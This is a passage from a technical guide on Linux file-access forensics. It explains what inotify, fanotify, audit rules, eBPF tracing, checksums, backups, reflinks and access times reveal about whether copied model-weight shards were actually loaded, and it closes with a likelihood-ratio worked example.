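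The delay before the close event may help to tell them apart. The Linux kernel sends this event only when nothing still refers to the open file, and a mapping counts as a reference (*file_table.c*). Radman (2014), in *inotify does not send events for a binary that's running*, observed this with a program file, which the kernel maps to run it. IN_OPEN arrived when the program started, but IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE arrived only when Radman ended it.

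A script that checks permissions normally closes each shard within milliseconds. A mapped load of 4.7 GB usually takes a second or more, and a server that computes directly from its mappings may hold them for weeks. If the log shows an hour between opening and closing, with no IN_ACCESS event, a mapped load is more likely than a permission check, although a program can leave a handle open for an hour and never use it. A short gap is also ambiguous, because a tool can map a shard, read the list of tensors in its header and close it almost at once.

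The gap between the logged times of two inotify events may be unreliable. An inotify event contains a number for the watch, the type of event, a number that links the two halves of a rename, and the file's name with its length, but no time. The listening program supplies any time in the log, usually the moment when it read the event from its queue. If the program was busy and collected both events together, it may have given them the same time.

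Goldstein notes that a watch can also report activity on files that were already open when it began. If an investigator starts watching a shard on Friday and the log contains IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE with no earlier IN_OPEN, some program probably had the shard open or mapped before the watch started. This is one of the few ways late monitoring can reveal earlier activity.

Deleting a shard can also reveal that another process is using it. When Radman deleted the running program's file, inotify reported a metadata change immediately but reported the deletion (IN_DELETE_SELF) only after the program ended. If a clean-up job removes a watched shard on Thursday and IN_DELETE_SELF arrives on Saturday, some process probably kept the shard open or mapped for those two days. Another hard link would also delay the event, so the investigator needs to know that the shard had only one name.

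### Gaps in an inotify log

An IN_ACCESS event is stronger evidence than a pair of open and close events because it shows that a program read from the file. Mount options that suppress access times do not affect it. However, it does not include the position or length of the read. A utility that reads the first few kilobytes of a shard and a checksum tool that reads all 4.7 GB both produce IN_OPEN, IN_ACCESS and IN_CLOSE_NOWRITE.

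The number of IN_ACCESS events doesn't show how much of a shard was read. The kernel merges an event with the previous one if the two are identical and the listener hasn't yet collected the earlier one. As a result, 4,700 read requests could produce anywhere from one event to 4,700, depending on how quickly the listener collects them. A high count does show that there were many read requests, but not which parts of the shard they covered, so a program may have read the same megabyte repeatedly.

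Inotify also doesn't report which process or user caused an event, so the listener can't easily distinguish its own reads from those of other programs. If an investigator computes checksums while the watch is running, the log gains 30 full reads that look like any other program's. Comparing the log with other evidence, such as a server's start time, may narrow down the candidates, but matching times are weaker evidence than a recorded process ID.

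A listener loses events when it falls too far behind. Suppose its queue can hold 16,384 events and a server reads several shards at once with ordinary requests. Successive events are then often for different shards, so the kernel can merge few of them. At 2 GB per second and 1 MB per request, the server generates about 2,000 events a second and could fill the queue in eight seconds. The kernel then drops further events and adds an overflow event, IN_Q_OVERFLOW, which doesn't identify the files whose events were dropped. After an overflow, the absence of a later event for a watched shard is weak evidence that the shard wasn't read.

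Inotify directory watches are not recursive, so a listener that monitors a whole tree has to add a watch for each new subdirectory. A copying tool may create /srv/copy and start writing shards before the listener adds a watch there. The listener can scan the new directory for files it missed, but the scan won't show whether another program opened them in the meantime.

Whether a watch reports a read also depends on the path a program uses to open the shard. A watch on a directory does not report a read through a hard link in another directory, but a watch on the shard itself covers every hard link. A watch on a directory of symbolic links does not report reads through those links, because opening one opens the shard in its real directory. If someone mounts another filesystem on top of a watched directory, the watch does not cover files in the new mount.

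Inotify on one machine also misses what other machines do with the same files on shared network storage. If the copied shards are on a storage server that ten machines can reach, a complete inotify log from one of them contains no record of what the other nine did.

### What fanotify adds

Fanotify reports similar events under names such as FAN_OPEN, FAN_ACCESS and FAN_CLOSE_NOWRITE, and includes the ID of the process that caused each one. According to the Linux manual page *fanotify(7)*, a listener can request the ID of the individual thread instead. An investigator can use the process ID to tell a nightly backup from an inference server that read the same shard, if somebody recorded which program had which ID.

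A fanotify event gives the listener a process ID, but the listener has to look up the program's name itself, and a checksum tool may exit before the lookup. Linux eventually reuses process IDs, so the ID alone may lead to the wrong program. A listener can avoid that by also requesting a pidfd, a handle that refers to one particular process. If the process has already ended when the listener collects the event, the kernel reports that no pidfd is available, and the investigator has only the process ID, without the program's name.

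The opening and closing events for a mapped shard may have different process IDs. The server's parent process may open and map the shard, then start a worker that inherits the mapping. If the parent exits first, the worker holds the last reference, and the kernel sends the closing event when the worker unmaps the shard or exits. An investigator who pairs events only by process ID could conclude that the parent never closed the shard and the worker never opened it.

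Fanotify can also merge consecutive events for the same file and process into a single event with several flags. An ordinary read might appear as one event with flags for opening, reading and closing, which still shows that the process read something, but not how many times. A mapped load might appear as one event with flags for opening and closing, so the record loses the delay between them that could have distinguished the load from a permission check.

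#### Mounts and filesystems

Fanotify's wider coverage is often more useful than the process ID it reports. According to the Linux manual page *fanotify_mark(2)*, a sufficiently privileged program can mark a whole filesystem since Linux 4.20. If such a mark existed before Monday, it would cover the copied shards from the moment the copying tool created them, even if nobody knew the copies existed.

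A fanotify mark on a single mount covers less than a mark on the whole filesystem. Administrators often make a host directory available inside a container with a bind mount, which attaches part of a filesystem at a second location. If the listener has marked only the host's mount at /srv, and the inference server reads the shards through the container's mount, the listener receives no events for those reads. A filesystem mark covers reads through either mount. Neither kind of mark would report reads by another machine on network storage.

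A listener may also have told the kernel to ignore certain files, as antivirus programs do to avoid examining an unchanged file repeatedly. Such a program often receives an event when a shard is first opened, examines the shard, and then ignores further openings until the contents change. For the copied shards, the log could show Monday's 10:20 checksum and none of the loads that followed. The result resembles an access time under relatime, except that opening the file after 24 hours produces no new event.

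#### Permission events

Fanotify can make a program wait until the listener allows or denies an access. FAN_OPEN_PERM requires permission before a program opens a file, and FAN_ACCESS_PERM requires it before each read request. The kernel never merges these permission events, so a complete log would show how many read requests a process attempted. Waiting for a decision on each of 140,000 requests would slow loading, which is a good reason not to use FAN_ACCESS_PERM on weight files.

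Goldstein's change improved speed but made FAN_ACCESS_PERM less complete. The kernel now sends these events only if a program was listening for permission events on that filesystem when the reader opened the file. A listener that starts on Friday will therefore miss permission events for a handle a server opened on Thursday, although it can still receive ordinary FAN_ACCESS events for the same reads.

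Some listeners pass their decisions to the audit system, so the audit log may contain entries about a shard even if no audit rule covers the shard.

### FAN_PRE_ACCESS and mapped files

Ordinary fanotify events, like inotify events, miss reads through a memory mapping. Linux 6.14, released in 2025, added an event that partly fills this gap. Goldstein (2024) introduced it for hierarchical storage managers, which keep rarely used files on slower storage and must fetch the contents before a program reads them. The kernel sends the event before a program accesses a file's contents, but only on filesystems that explicitly support it.

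*fanotify* (Goldstein, 2025) documents the FAN_PRE_ACCESS event, which includes where the access will begin and how many bytes it will cover. The kernel rounds this range outwards to whole pages. With ordinary read requests, a tool that reads the first 100,000 bytes of a shard would produce a range of 102,400 bytes, or 25 pages, while a checksum tool would produce a series of ranges that runs to the end of the file. An investigator could add up the ranges to find out whether a process had requested the whole file, which no other inotify or fanotify event can show.

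A FAN_PRE_ACCESS event doesn't prove that an ordinary read succeeded, because the kernel sends it before the access and the read may still fail. The kernel also sends the event before writes, so the copying tool could produce ranges that cover every byte of the new shard. The investigator needs other events, such as a change to the contents or the closing of a file opened for writing, to distinguish the copying from a later read.

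#### Why page-fault events did not last

Development versions of Linux 6.14 also sent the event on page faults. When a program touched a mapped page that was not yet in memory, the kernel sent an event for that page or the group of pages it belonged to. It also turned off readahead for the monitored files, because readahead could have loaded pages without an event. These events would have shown with unusual precision which parts of a mapped shard a program used.

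Even in that version, the page-fault code for ordinary cached files sent an event only if the page was missing from the cache. If the shards were still in the cache from being copied, a server could therefore have mapped them and loaded the model without causing any page-fault events.

The developers removed the page-fault events before the release because of a possible deadlock, in which programs wait for each other forever. An automated testing system, syzbot, had found the fault, according to Kara's *Merge tag 'fsnotify_for_v6.14-rc7'*. It involved freezing, which pauses writes to a filesystem (for example, while an administrator takes a snapshot). The deadlock could arise like this:

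1. A program starts writing to one file, using data from a second file that it has mapped. Both are on the same filesystem. The kernel will not complete a freeze until this write has finished.
2. An administrator requests a freeze. It waits for the program's write, and new writes have to wait for the freeze.
3. The program's write touches a missing page of the mapped file. The kernel sends an event to the storage manager and waits for a reply.
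4. The storage manager tries to write the missing contents to the filesystem, but has to wait for the freeze to end.

The write is waiting for the storage manager, which is waiting for the freeze, which is waiting for the write. Shortly before the release, Kara and Goldstein replaced the page-fault events with a single event that is generated when a program creates a mapping and covers the whole range.

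This is enough for a storage manager. *fsnotify* (Goldstein, 2025) states that the kernel must have sent at least one event covering any part of a file before a program accesses that part. The event may cover more than that part, so the storage manager may fetch some data unnecessarily, but the program never reads an empty page.

The extra coverage removes most of the record's precision. If a tool maps a 4.7 GB shard to read a header of a few kilobytes, the event covers all 4.7 GB. The event would look the same if a server mapped the shard and used every weight, or if a mixture-of-experts model left a quarter of its experts unused. A server that computes from the mapping for a week produces only one event, at the start.

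The event is still better evidence than an access time from a mapping. The kernel sends it for each new mapping, regardless of the 24-hour condition, and supplies the process ID. The event can also distinguish a mapped load from a script that only opened the shard. But the kernel sends no other type of event for a mapping, so an antivirus program that uses FAN_OPEN_PERM and FAN_ACCESS_PERM will be notified only when the shard is opened. Unless the machine ran a storage manager or a similar listener, there will be no record of the mapping.

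#### An error in the reported position

Early versions of the mapping event could also give the wrong position. The kernel function that creates mappings uses positions in pages, while the event uses bytes, and the code converted between them by dividing by the page size instead of multiplying. Roberts (2025), in *fsnotify*, found the error during a code review and corrected it in October 2025.

Suppose a server maps part of a shard, starting 1 GiB from the beginning, at page 262,144. A kernel with this fault divides the page number by 4,096 to get 64, then rounds down to the start of a page, so the event shows a range that starts at byte 0. The same would happen for any starting point within a 4.7 GB shard, so an event that appears to cover the start of the shard could refer to any part of it. Events for a mapping of the whole shard are unaffected because they start at byte 0 anyway. Goldstein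 (2025), in *fanotify24*, added a test that checks the reported position and length for mappings, reads and writes.

### What an audit rule for reading records

Audit rules are a more likely source for an investigator, because the audit system has its own log and writes the process, the user and the file together. An administrator can write a rule that asks for read access to a directory:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/copy -F perm=r -F key=weights
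```

With `always,exit`, the kernel checks the rule when a system call finishes and writes a record if the call matches. `arch=b64` selects 64-bit system calls, so 32-bit programs need a second rule. `dir` covers the directory and its subdirectories, `perm=r` selects read access, and `key` labels the records so they are easy to find.

The read permission selects calls that open a file for reading, which the kernel identifies from the call's flags. It does not select the read requests that follow. According to Ubuntu's manual for the `auditctl` command, the read and write system calls are left out because they "would overwhelm the logs". If each read request were logged, loading the 140 GB model in 1 MB requests would add about 140,000 events. With this rule, loading it adds 30 events if the server opens each shard once.

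The audit system's developers were discussing this approach by 2006. Griffis suggested that rules should be able to filter open calls by the access requested, to reduce unwanted data. Grubb (2006), in *File watching*, agreed and said that the permission option of `auditctl` had allowed this. Grubb also wanted a field that made it easy to see which permission a program had requested. Filtering by requested access suits security monitoring, where the administrator mainly wants to know who gained access to a file, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know how much of a shard a program read.

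#### A sample record

Suppose the rule was in place on Thursday when the inference server from the earlier /proc listings started. The command `ausearch -k weights -i` finds the records with that label and turns most numeric codes into readable text. This is an invented and shortened example:

```
type=PATH msg=audit(06/04/26 11:00:04.218:9147) : item=0
  name=/srv/copy/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors
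  inode=786451 dev=08:02 mode=file,644 ouid=deploy
type=CWD msg=audit(06/04/26 11:00:04.218:9147) : cwd=/srv/app
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(06/04/26 11:00:04.218:9147) : arch=x86_64
  syscall=openat success=yes exit=9 a2=80000 ppid=4101 pid=4182
  auid=mreed uid=inference comm=python3 exe=/usr/bin/python3.12
  key=weights
```

The three parts share the event number 9147, so they describe one system call.

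| Information | Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Process | `pid`, `comm`, `exe` | Process 4182 was running Python |
| User | `uid` | The process was running under the account `inference` |
| Login identity | `auid` | Someone had originally logged in as `mreed` |
| Path | `name` | The program opened the first shard of the copy |
| Inode | `inode`, `dev` | The shard was inode 786451 on device 08:02 |
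| Result | `success`, `exit` | The call succeeded and returned handle 9 |
| Access requested | `a2` | The program asked for read access only |

In the last line, the third argument of the `openat` call, `a2`, holds the opening flags in hexadecimal. Read-only access has the value 0 (Thompson, 2006, *File watching*), so it adds nothing to the number. The 80000 here comes from an unrelated flag that closes the handle if the process starts another program. A write-only request would add 1. A real record from 2016, posted with the question *audit only changes to files*, has the value 241 for a file that a Java program opened for writing. That record is of the older `open` call, whose flags are in the second argument, `a1`.

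The flags show what access the program requested, and `success=yes` shows that the kernel granted it. The record therefore proves that process 4182 obtained a handle with permission to read the shard. The log does not show whether the process then read any bytes, created a mapping or closed the handle immediately. On the ladder of claims, the record proves that a program opened the copy and gives unusually good evidence of which program it was.

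The inode and process numbers connect the log to the earlier listings, where process 4182 had handle 9 open on the same inode. If an investigator had saved those listings, they would show that the process later mapped the shard. If the server had exited before anyone looked, the audit record could still identify the process that opened the shard.

The login identity stays the same when a person switches to another account, so it can help trace activity under a shared account such as `inference` back to the person who logged in. But a server that starts automatically with the machine usually has no login identity. The log then shows `auid=unset` or 4294967295, the number the audit system uses for an unset identity, according to the Linux manual page *audit.rules(7)*. For example, the 2016 record of the Java program included a user but no login identity.

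The `syscall` field shows which call produced a record. This matters because the read permission also matches a few calls that only read a file's metadata, so a record under this rule doesn't always mean that a process tried to open the shard. Failed attempts to open it can also appear, with `success=no` and an error in the `exit` field. In those cases, the process did not obtain a handle from the call.

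#### Missing audit records

An empty search result may mean that the audit rule was never active. Many systems install a default rule, `never,task`, that makes every new process skip the other audit rules to avoid a small loss of speed. An administrator could add the rule for /srv/copy and see it listed even though the kernel ignores it for every new process. `auditctl -l` shows whether the default rule is still there.

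A process leaves no audit record when it reads or maps the shard through a handle that it opened before the administrator added the rule or that it inherited from its parent. Inotify and ordinary fanotify events, by contrast, can report reads through an existing handle.

Programs can also open files through io_uring, an interface that lets them queue requests for the kernel. The audit system has a separate list of rules for those requests, so the example rule does not cover them. An administrator needs a second rule to log files opened either way.

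The documentation is inconsistent about mount points. According to *audit.rules(7)*, a directory rule does not continue into another filesystem mounted below that directory, so a rule for /srv would miss the copy if /srv/copy were a separate disk. Ubuntu's manual describes the same limit for disks mounted after the rule was added, but says that filesystems already mounted are covered automatically. In both versions, the administrator can use `-q` to include a mounted directory. The quickest way to check a particular machine is to open a scratch file in the mounted directory and see whether a record appears.

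The kernel may also lose records under load. By default, it queues up to 64 records until the audit daemon, which writes the log, collects them. Opening 30 shards in quick succession can produce 90 records if each opening produces three, as in the sample. The kernel's default is to wait up to a minute for the daemon to catch up, so a healthy machine should not lose any records. If the daemon has stopped or the disk is very slow, some of the 30 openings may be missing from the log.

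`auditctl -s` shows how many records the kernel has discarded because its queue was full, but not which files those records concerned. A count of zero is reassuring but not conclusive, because an administrator can reset the counter. The audit daemon also normally deletes its oldest log files as new ones fill up, so on a busy machine Monday's records may be gone by Friday.

An administrator can lock the audit configuration until the next restart. The kernel then refuses and logs any attempt to change the rules. If the investigator finds the configuration locked and knows when it was locked, the rules in the current list must have applied since then. A missing record is then considerably stronger evidence that no program opened the shard, provided that the rule covers the directory and the kernel lost no records.

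### Tracing reads and mappings in the kernel

An administrator who needs more detail can trace the kernel functions that handle reads and mappings, commonly with eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. Before an ordinary read, the kernel calls a check that receives the open file, the starting position and the number of bytes. Before it creates a mapping, it calls `security_mmap_file`, whose calling function has the file, position and length. A tracer at these points can record the time, process, inode and range of every request, so it can show that a process requested a read or mapping of all 4.7 GB of a shard. It cannot show which mapped pages the process then used. Tracing page faults would add some of that detail, but the kernel can add neighbouring pages to the page table without a separate fault for each. The functions also change between kernel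 versions, and the compiler may merge a small one into its caller, so the tracer cannot attach to it. An investigator should therefore test the tracer with an ordinary read and a mapped load on the same kernel before treating a lack of records as evidence that a file was not read.

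## Reads that happen without any loading

An audit record or a trace can show which process opened a shard, but many ordinary programs open weight files for reasons unrelated to running the model, and several read all 140 GB. An investigator who finds evidence of a full read therefore needs to know which programs could have caused it and how the traces they leave differ from those left by loading the model.

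### Checksums, transfers and backups

A checksum program such as `sha256sum` reads each shard from the first byte to the last with ordinary read requests. It usually processes the shards in name order and needs only a few megabytes of memory.

People often run several such programs in a row. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, the suggested checks for a suspicious shard were counting its bytes, computing its checksum, printing its raw contents and listing its tensors with a short Python script, none of which loads a model.

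Verifying a transfer doesn't always involve reading the copy. rsync, a common program for synchronising files between machines, checks every file it transfers, but according to its manual it computes the checksum during the transfer. Korb (2012), in *How does rsync file verification work?*, explained that rsync does not verify the data after writing it to disk. If rsync made Monday's copy, its built-in check would not have caused a later read of the finished shards.

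By default, a repeat rsync run skips files whose size and modification time match, so it reads none of the shards. With `--checksum`, both machines read every file whose size matches, here all 140 GB on each side. If a shard differs, rsync reads the source again to transfer it, as *using "--checksum" for local sync* describes.

If the first rsync run did not preserve modification times, the next run treats every shard as changed. It normally builds a new file and moves it into place, so each shard gets a new inode and loses its old access time. A nightly job that does not preserve modification times would accidentally erase the timestamp evidence of the previous day's reads.

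A backup program usually reads the whole copy on its first run. If it compares sizes and modification times, as rsync does, it skips unchanged shards on later runs. Such a backup is a good explanation for a full read on Monday night but a poor one for a full read a week later. Like restic, rsync has an option to open files with O_NOATIME, which leaves the access times unchanged.

Uploading the weights or copying them locally also reads every byte. An upload produces about 140 GB of outgoing network traffic, and a local copy produces 140 GB of writes. The uploading program may read the shards twice if it computes checksums first. Neither operation loads the model, but each creates another copy of the weights that somebody could load elsewhere, so the investigator has to follow that copy too.

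### Why malware scanners often skip the shards

Many malware scanners have file size limits, so a scanner may not explain an unexpected read of a large weight file. ClamAV, a widely used open-source scanner, has a default limit of 100 MB per file, or 5 MB when it scans files as programs access them, according to the Arch Linux manual page for version 1.5.3. An administrator can raise these limits, but ClamAV cannot scan a file larger than 2 GB. It would therefore skip every 4.7 GB shard in the running example, though it may open a shard before rejecting it.

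Oracle's *Maximum file size to scan* describes a similar setting, which defaults to 1 GB because large files are slow to scan and unlikely to be executable. Other scanners may have no such limit, so the investigator should check the product and its configuration.

A scan with a size limit can skip the shards but still read the small configuration files beside them, so the access times of the configuration files may change while those of the shards do not. A server that reads its configuration and fails before it reaches the weights can leave the same pattern. ClamAV has an option to report files that exceed its limits, but it is off by default, so the shards may not appear in its log.

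### Listing every tensor from the header

A program can describe the weights in a safetensors file without reading them. According to *Crate safetensors* on Docs.rs, the file begins with an 8-byte number that gives the length of the header, followed by the JSON header and then the tensor data.

Suppose the header of the first shard is 3,000 bytes long. The file might begin like this:

```
Bytes 0 to 7:      b8 0b 00 00 00 00 00 00
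Bytes 8 to 3,007:  {"model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight":
                     {"dtype": "BF16",
                      "shape": [8192, 8192],
                      "data_offsets": [0, 134217728]},
                    ...}
Bytes 3,008 on:    tensor data
```

A tool that lists the tensors works as follows:

1. It reads the first 8 bytes and converts them to the number 3,000.
2. It reads the next 3,000 bytes, which contain the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor in the shard.
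3. It multiplies the dimensions of each shape to count the parameters. The tensor above has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million.

The offsets count from the start of the tensor data, so this tensor occupies 134,217,728 bytes, starting at position 3,008. That is 2 bytes per parameter, as expected for BF16, a 16-bit number format. The tool gets all this information without reading any weights.

If the other headers are the same length, the tool requests 90,240 bytes from the 30 shards, less than a millionth of the 140 GB. The kernel may fetch more through readahead, perhaps 128 KB per shard, but that totals only about 4 MB. Hugging Face limits headers to 100 MB, so even the longest header would take up only about 2% of a 4.7 GB shard.

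The 16-byte shard in the forum thread is a valid file that contains no tensors. Its first 8 bytes give a header length of 8, and the other 8 are an empty pair of braces and six spaces.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how to fetch a header over the internet with two small requests. Hugging Face uses this method to display model information on its website, such as BLOOM's count of 176,247,271,424 parameters. If someone requests the headers of the copied shards from another machine, the web server on the machine that stores the shards reads them. Docs.rs' *hf-fetch-model 0.10.2* describes a tool that lists tensors from both local and remote files.

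Python tools are harder to tell apart from an inference server at first. The script in the forum thread would probably appear as `python3`, and if it maps the shard, it can leave the same access time and events as a mapped load.

### The readers beside a real load

The table entries apply to default settings unless they list an option. The byte counts are for the copy on the second machine, and the process names are typical examples.

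| Activity | Process name | Bytes read from the copy | Order | Traces besides the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | `sha256sum` | 140 GB | Each shard from start to end | Access-time checks, read events, cached pages |
| rsync's check during the transfer | `rsync` | None from the finished files | Does not apply | The new files |
| Repeat rsync with `--checksum` | `rsync` | 140 GB | Each shard from start to end | As for a checksum |
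| First backup | `restic` or `rsync` | 140 GB | Usually start to end, perhaps several shards at once | Read events and cached pages; access times may not change |
| ClamAV scan | `clamscan` or `clamd` | Little or nothing from the shards | Small files only | Access times on configuration files |
| Upload | Often `rsync` or `python3` | 140 GB, or 280 GB with a separate checksum | Usually start to end | As for a checksum, plus network traffic |
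| Ordinary second copy | `cp` | 140 GB | Each shard from start to end | As for a checksum, plus 140 GB of writes |
| Header listing | Often `python3` | About 90 KB requested | The start of each shard | Access-time check; a few cached pages per shard |
| Real load | Often `python3` or `llama-server` | Up to 140 GB | Often tensor by tensor | Mappings or read events; usually large memory use afterwards |

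The order in which a file was read is limited evidence of whether it was loaded. Some loaders read whole files from start to end, as a checksum does, and a loader that reads tensors in stored order does much the same. Jumps between distant tensors would be unusual for a checksum, but few machines record the positions of reads.

### Why duration does not identify a load

If the disk supplies 2 GB per second and is the slowest part of the process, reading 140 GB takes 70 seconds for either a checksum or a load.

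Other factors can change the time in either case. A checksum takes 280 seconds if the processor can compute it at only 0.5 GB per second. A loader that makes small reads may not use the disk's full speed. An upload over a 10-gigabit network takes at least 112 seconds, because the connection carries at most 1.25 GB per second. If the shards are already in the page cache, a checksum or a load may take much less than 70 seconds.

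A process's run time can still rule out a full read. A process that ran for 10 seconds could have read at most 20 GB from this disk, so it did not read all the weights unless much of the copy was already in memory.

The spacing of the access times can also help show how much of each shard was read. At 2 GB per second, reading one shard takes about 2.3 seconds. If the 30 access times are about 2.3 seconds apart, in name order, a program probably read each shard in full before starting the next. A header listing would normally put all 30 times within a second or so. But a server that maps every shard before copying any weights also produces closely spaced times, and a server that loads one shard at a time produces the same spacing as a checksum.

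Evidence about the process is more useful than the time it took:

- **Which program was it?** The name `sha256sum` strongly suggests a checksum. The name `python3` could mean a checksum script, an upload or an inference server, so the investigator also needs the full command and, if possible, the script it ran.
- **Which libraries did it use?** The `maps` file of a running process lists its libraries. An inference server commonly has PyTorch and the graphics processor maker's libraries mapped, whereas `sha256sum` needs neither. The forum script reads the header with NumPy, a library for working with arrays of numbers, so it doesn't need PyTorch. A header tool that happens to use PyTorch would have many of the same libraries as a server.
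- **How much accelerator memory did it hold?** A checksum program needs none. A server that keeps all the weights on graphics processors needs at least 140 GB between them, and often reserves more for processing requests. Little accelerator memory doesn't exclude a load, because llama.cpp can run a model from main memory.
- **Did the process continue after the read?** `sha256sum` exits when it has finished the last shard, while an inference server normally stays on to wait for requests. There are exceptions on both sides. A backup service may run for months, and a script may load a model, produce one answer and exit.

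Most of these observations need a record from around the time of the read, because a process's /proc files disappear when it ends.

### Copies that share disk blocks

A clone, or reflink, shares the original's disk blocks until a program changes one of the two files. To make one, a program must open the source for reading, according to Arch Linux's *FICLONE(2const)*.

If the second machine uses Btrfs or XFS, someone there could quickly clone `/srv/copy` to `/srv/test` on Thursday, using almost no extra disk space.

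Phoronix's *GNU Coreutils 9.0* reports that `cp` now tries to clone files by default, and CentOS backported the change to an older version. If the filesystem cannot share blocks, `cp` makes an ordinary copy. The command's options do not always show whether a file was cloned. Murphy (2021) passed on a report that `cp --reflink=never` still shared blocks on Btrfs because it used a different system call, `copy_file_range`, which can also create clones.

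#### What the source code shows

Debian's *remap_range.c* contains the general cloning code from Linux 6.18. When `cp` clones a shard, the kernel takes these steps:

1. It confirms that both files are on the same filesystem, that the program opened the source for reading and that it opened the new file for writing.
2. It checks read permission on the source and write permission on the new file. Google's copy of a slightly older version shows that this step calls the machine's security module, if it has one, and can send a fanotify permission event.
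3. It saves any unsaved changes in either file to disk.
4. It updates the modification and change times of the new file.
5. The filesystem makes the new file refer to the existing blocks.
6. The kernel sends an access event for the source and a modification event for the new file.

Neither this sequence nor the filesystem code updates the source's access time. In Google's copy of the Btrfs code, cloning copies references to the data and updates only the new file's times. The XFS function in Tangled's *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)* has no access-time update.

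An IN_ACCESS event usually shows that a program read from the file, but a reflink is therefore an exception. A watch on `/srv/copy` would report IN_ACCESS for each cloned shard, even though the program received none of its contents. The read-permission checks show only that the program was allowed to read the shard.

Cloning through `copy_file_range` can also inflate a process's read counter. In Android's *read write*, the kernel adds the full length of the copied range to `rchar`, even if the filesystem only shared the blocks. A process that clones all 30 shards this way would appear to have read 140 GB. The direct cloning call that `cp` tries first adds nothing to that counter.

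Deduplication makes two existing files share blocks if their contents are identical, so the kernel first has to compare them. The Debian code reads both files through the page cache, but it doesn't update their access times or send an access event. Deduplication tools often read files beforehand to compute checksums and find matches, and those ordinary reads may leave the usual traces.

| Operation | Contents read from the source | Source's access time | Access event for the source | Increase in `rchar` for 140 GB |
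|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy with read requests | All | Changes if the mount option allows | Yes | 140 GB |
| Direct cloning call | None, or almost none | Unchanged | Yes | None |
| Cloning through copy_file_range | None, or almost none | Unchanged | Yes | 140 GB |
| Kernel's comparison for deduplication | All, if the files match | Unchanged | No | None |

Clones matter most when someone loads the model from the second set of files. Suppose a server loads the weights from `/srv/test` on Thursday afternoon. The load produces new access times and cached pages for the inodes in `/srv/test` but not for those in `/srv/copy`. An investigator who examined only `/srv/copy` could correctly conclude that no program had read those files since Monday and still miss the load.

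The investigator should therefore search the rest of the filesystem for files of the same sizes. OpenJDK's *JDK 8264744* explains that a clone looks like an independent file except for its effect on disk space. The command `filefrag -v`, which revealed the shared blocks in the case Murphy reported, lists where a file's contents are on the disk. If shards in two directories occupy the same blocks, either they are clones or a program has deduplicated them, but the list doesn't show when that happened or which file came first.

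## Inferring from the traces whether a copy was loaded

Access times are usually the first traces an investigator sees, since any file listing can show them. The two simple arguments from access times, that a program loaded the copy and that no program did, both fail on ordinary machines, but a weaker version of each holds.

### Two arguments from the access time

The argument for loading goes like this:

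1. The access time moved after the copying finished.
2. Only a load would have moved it.
3. Therefore, a program loaded the copy.

The argument against loading runs the other way:

1. A load always moves the access time.
2. The access time did not move.
3. Therefore, no program loaded the copy.

In both cases the conclusion follows from the premises, but one premise is a false generalisation about Linux. The investigator can check the other premise on the machine.

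A checksum, an upload or a tool that lists tensors can move the access time, so the first argument is wrong to assume that only a load does. In the running example, the administrator's checksum at 10:20 on Monday moves all 30 access times before any server starts. Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), review how examiners reconstruct events from digital records. They give antivirus scans as an example of activity that changes a system at the same time as the event of interest. They also insist that a timestamp is not itself an event. An examiner infers the event, and several different events may have left the same value.

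The weaker inference is only that a program read or newly mapped the file. If the access time is later than the change time, this happened at the recorded access time, unless the copying tool preserved a timestamp from a machine whose clock ran fast. To infer that the file was loaded, the investigator has to rule out other programs that could have read it. An audit log could largely do this if it covered the directory from the moment of the copying and showed that only an inference server had opened the shards. Even then, the server might have run out of memory before it finished loading them.

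In the second argument, the false premise is that a load always moves the access time. Under relatime, the server that loads the shards at 11:00 on Monday leaves the access times at 10:20. The weaker version needs several conditions:

- The kernel applied relatime or strictatime on every mount through which a program could reach the files, from the copying until the inspection.
- The files were on an ordinary, writable local filesystem, and not in the lower layer of an overlay or in a read-only snapshot.
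- Any program that might have loaded them used read requests or mappings, without the O_NOATIME flag.
- The investigator has the current timestamps, and not a disk image that lacks recent lazytime updates.

If all of these conditions hold and the access time still equals the creation time, no program loaded the weights from those files. A program could still have loaded a clone of them.

An access time counts as "did not move" only if it has not changed since the kernel created the file. An access time that changed on Monday at 10:20 and then stayed the same until Friday doesn't count.

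In another *SoK*, on how intrusion detectors reason about time, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) separate two questions: whether a conclusion follows from the records, and whether the records match what happened on the machine. The investigator can answer the first with the relatime rule, but the second depends on the conditions listed above, each of which needs separate evidence.

### Likelihood ratios

An access time is what Farmer and Venema, in *Forensic discovery with MACtimes*, call a secondary effect of activity, as opposed to a direct observation of it. Since a secondary effect can have several causes, it helps to ask how much more often it would appear if a program had loaded the copy than if none had. Forensic scientists call the answer a likelihood ratio. Gruber (2025), in *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence*, sets out how it changes a belief:

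```
likelihood ratio = P(trace if loaded) / P(trace if not loaded)
posterior odds   = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

The prior odds are the odds before considering the trace, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Two cases with invented inputs show how different the results can be. In both, the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that a program loaded the copy.

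In the first case, the copy is at an organisation whose staff are supposed to hash every copy after transferring it, and its access time has moved. The probability that the access time would move is 1 if a program loaded the copy, and 0.95 if no program did, because the staff occasionally forget the hash. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. The odds that the copy was loaded rise from 0.25 to 0.263, and the probability from 20% to about 21%.

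In the second case, an audit record shows an inference server opening all 30 shards. The investigator puts the probability of such a record at 0.9 if a program loaded the copy, since the audit system may have missed it, and at 0.01 if none did, since a server may open every shard and then fail. The likelihood ratio is 90, which raises the odds that the copy was loaded to 22.5 to 1, or a probability of about 96%.

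The same sums are easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary copies, of which 200 have been loaded:

| Trace | Loaded copies with the trace | Other copies with the trace | Share loaded, given the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access time moved, staff hash every copy | 200 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 200 of 960, or 21% |
| Audit record of a server opening all shards | 180 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 180 of 188, or 96% |

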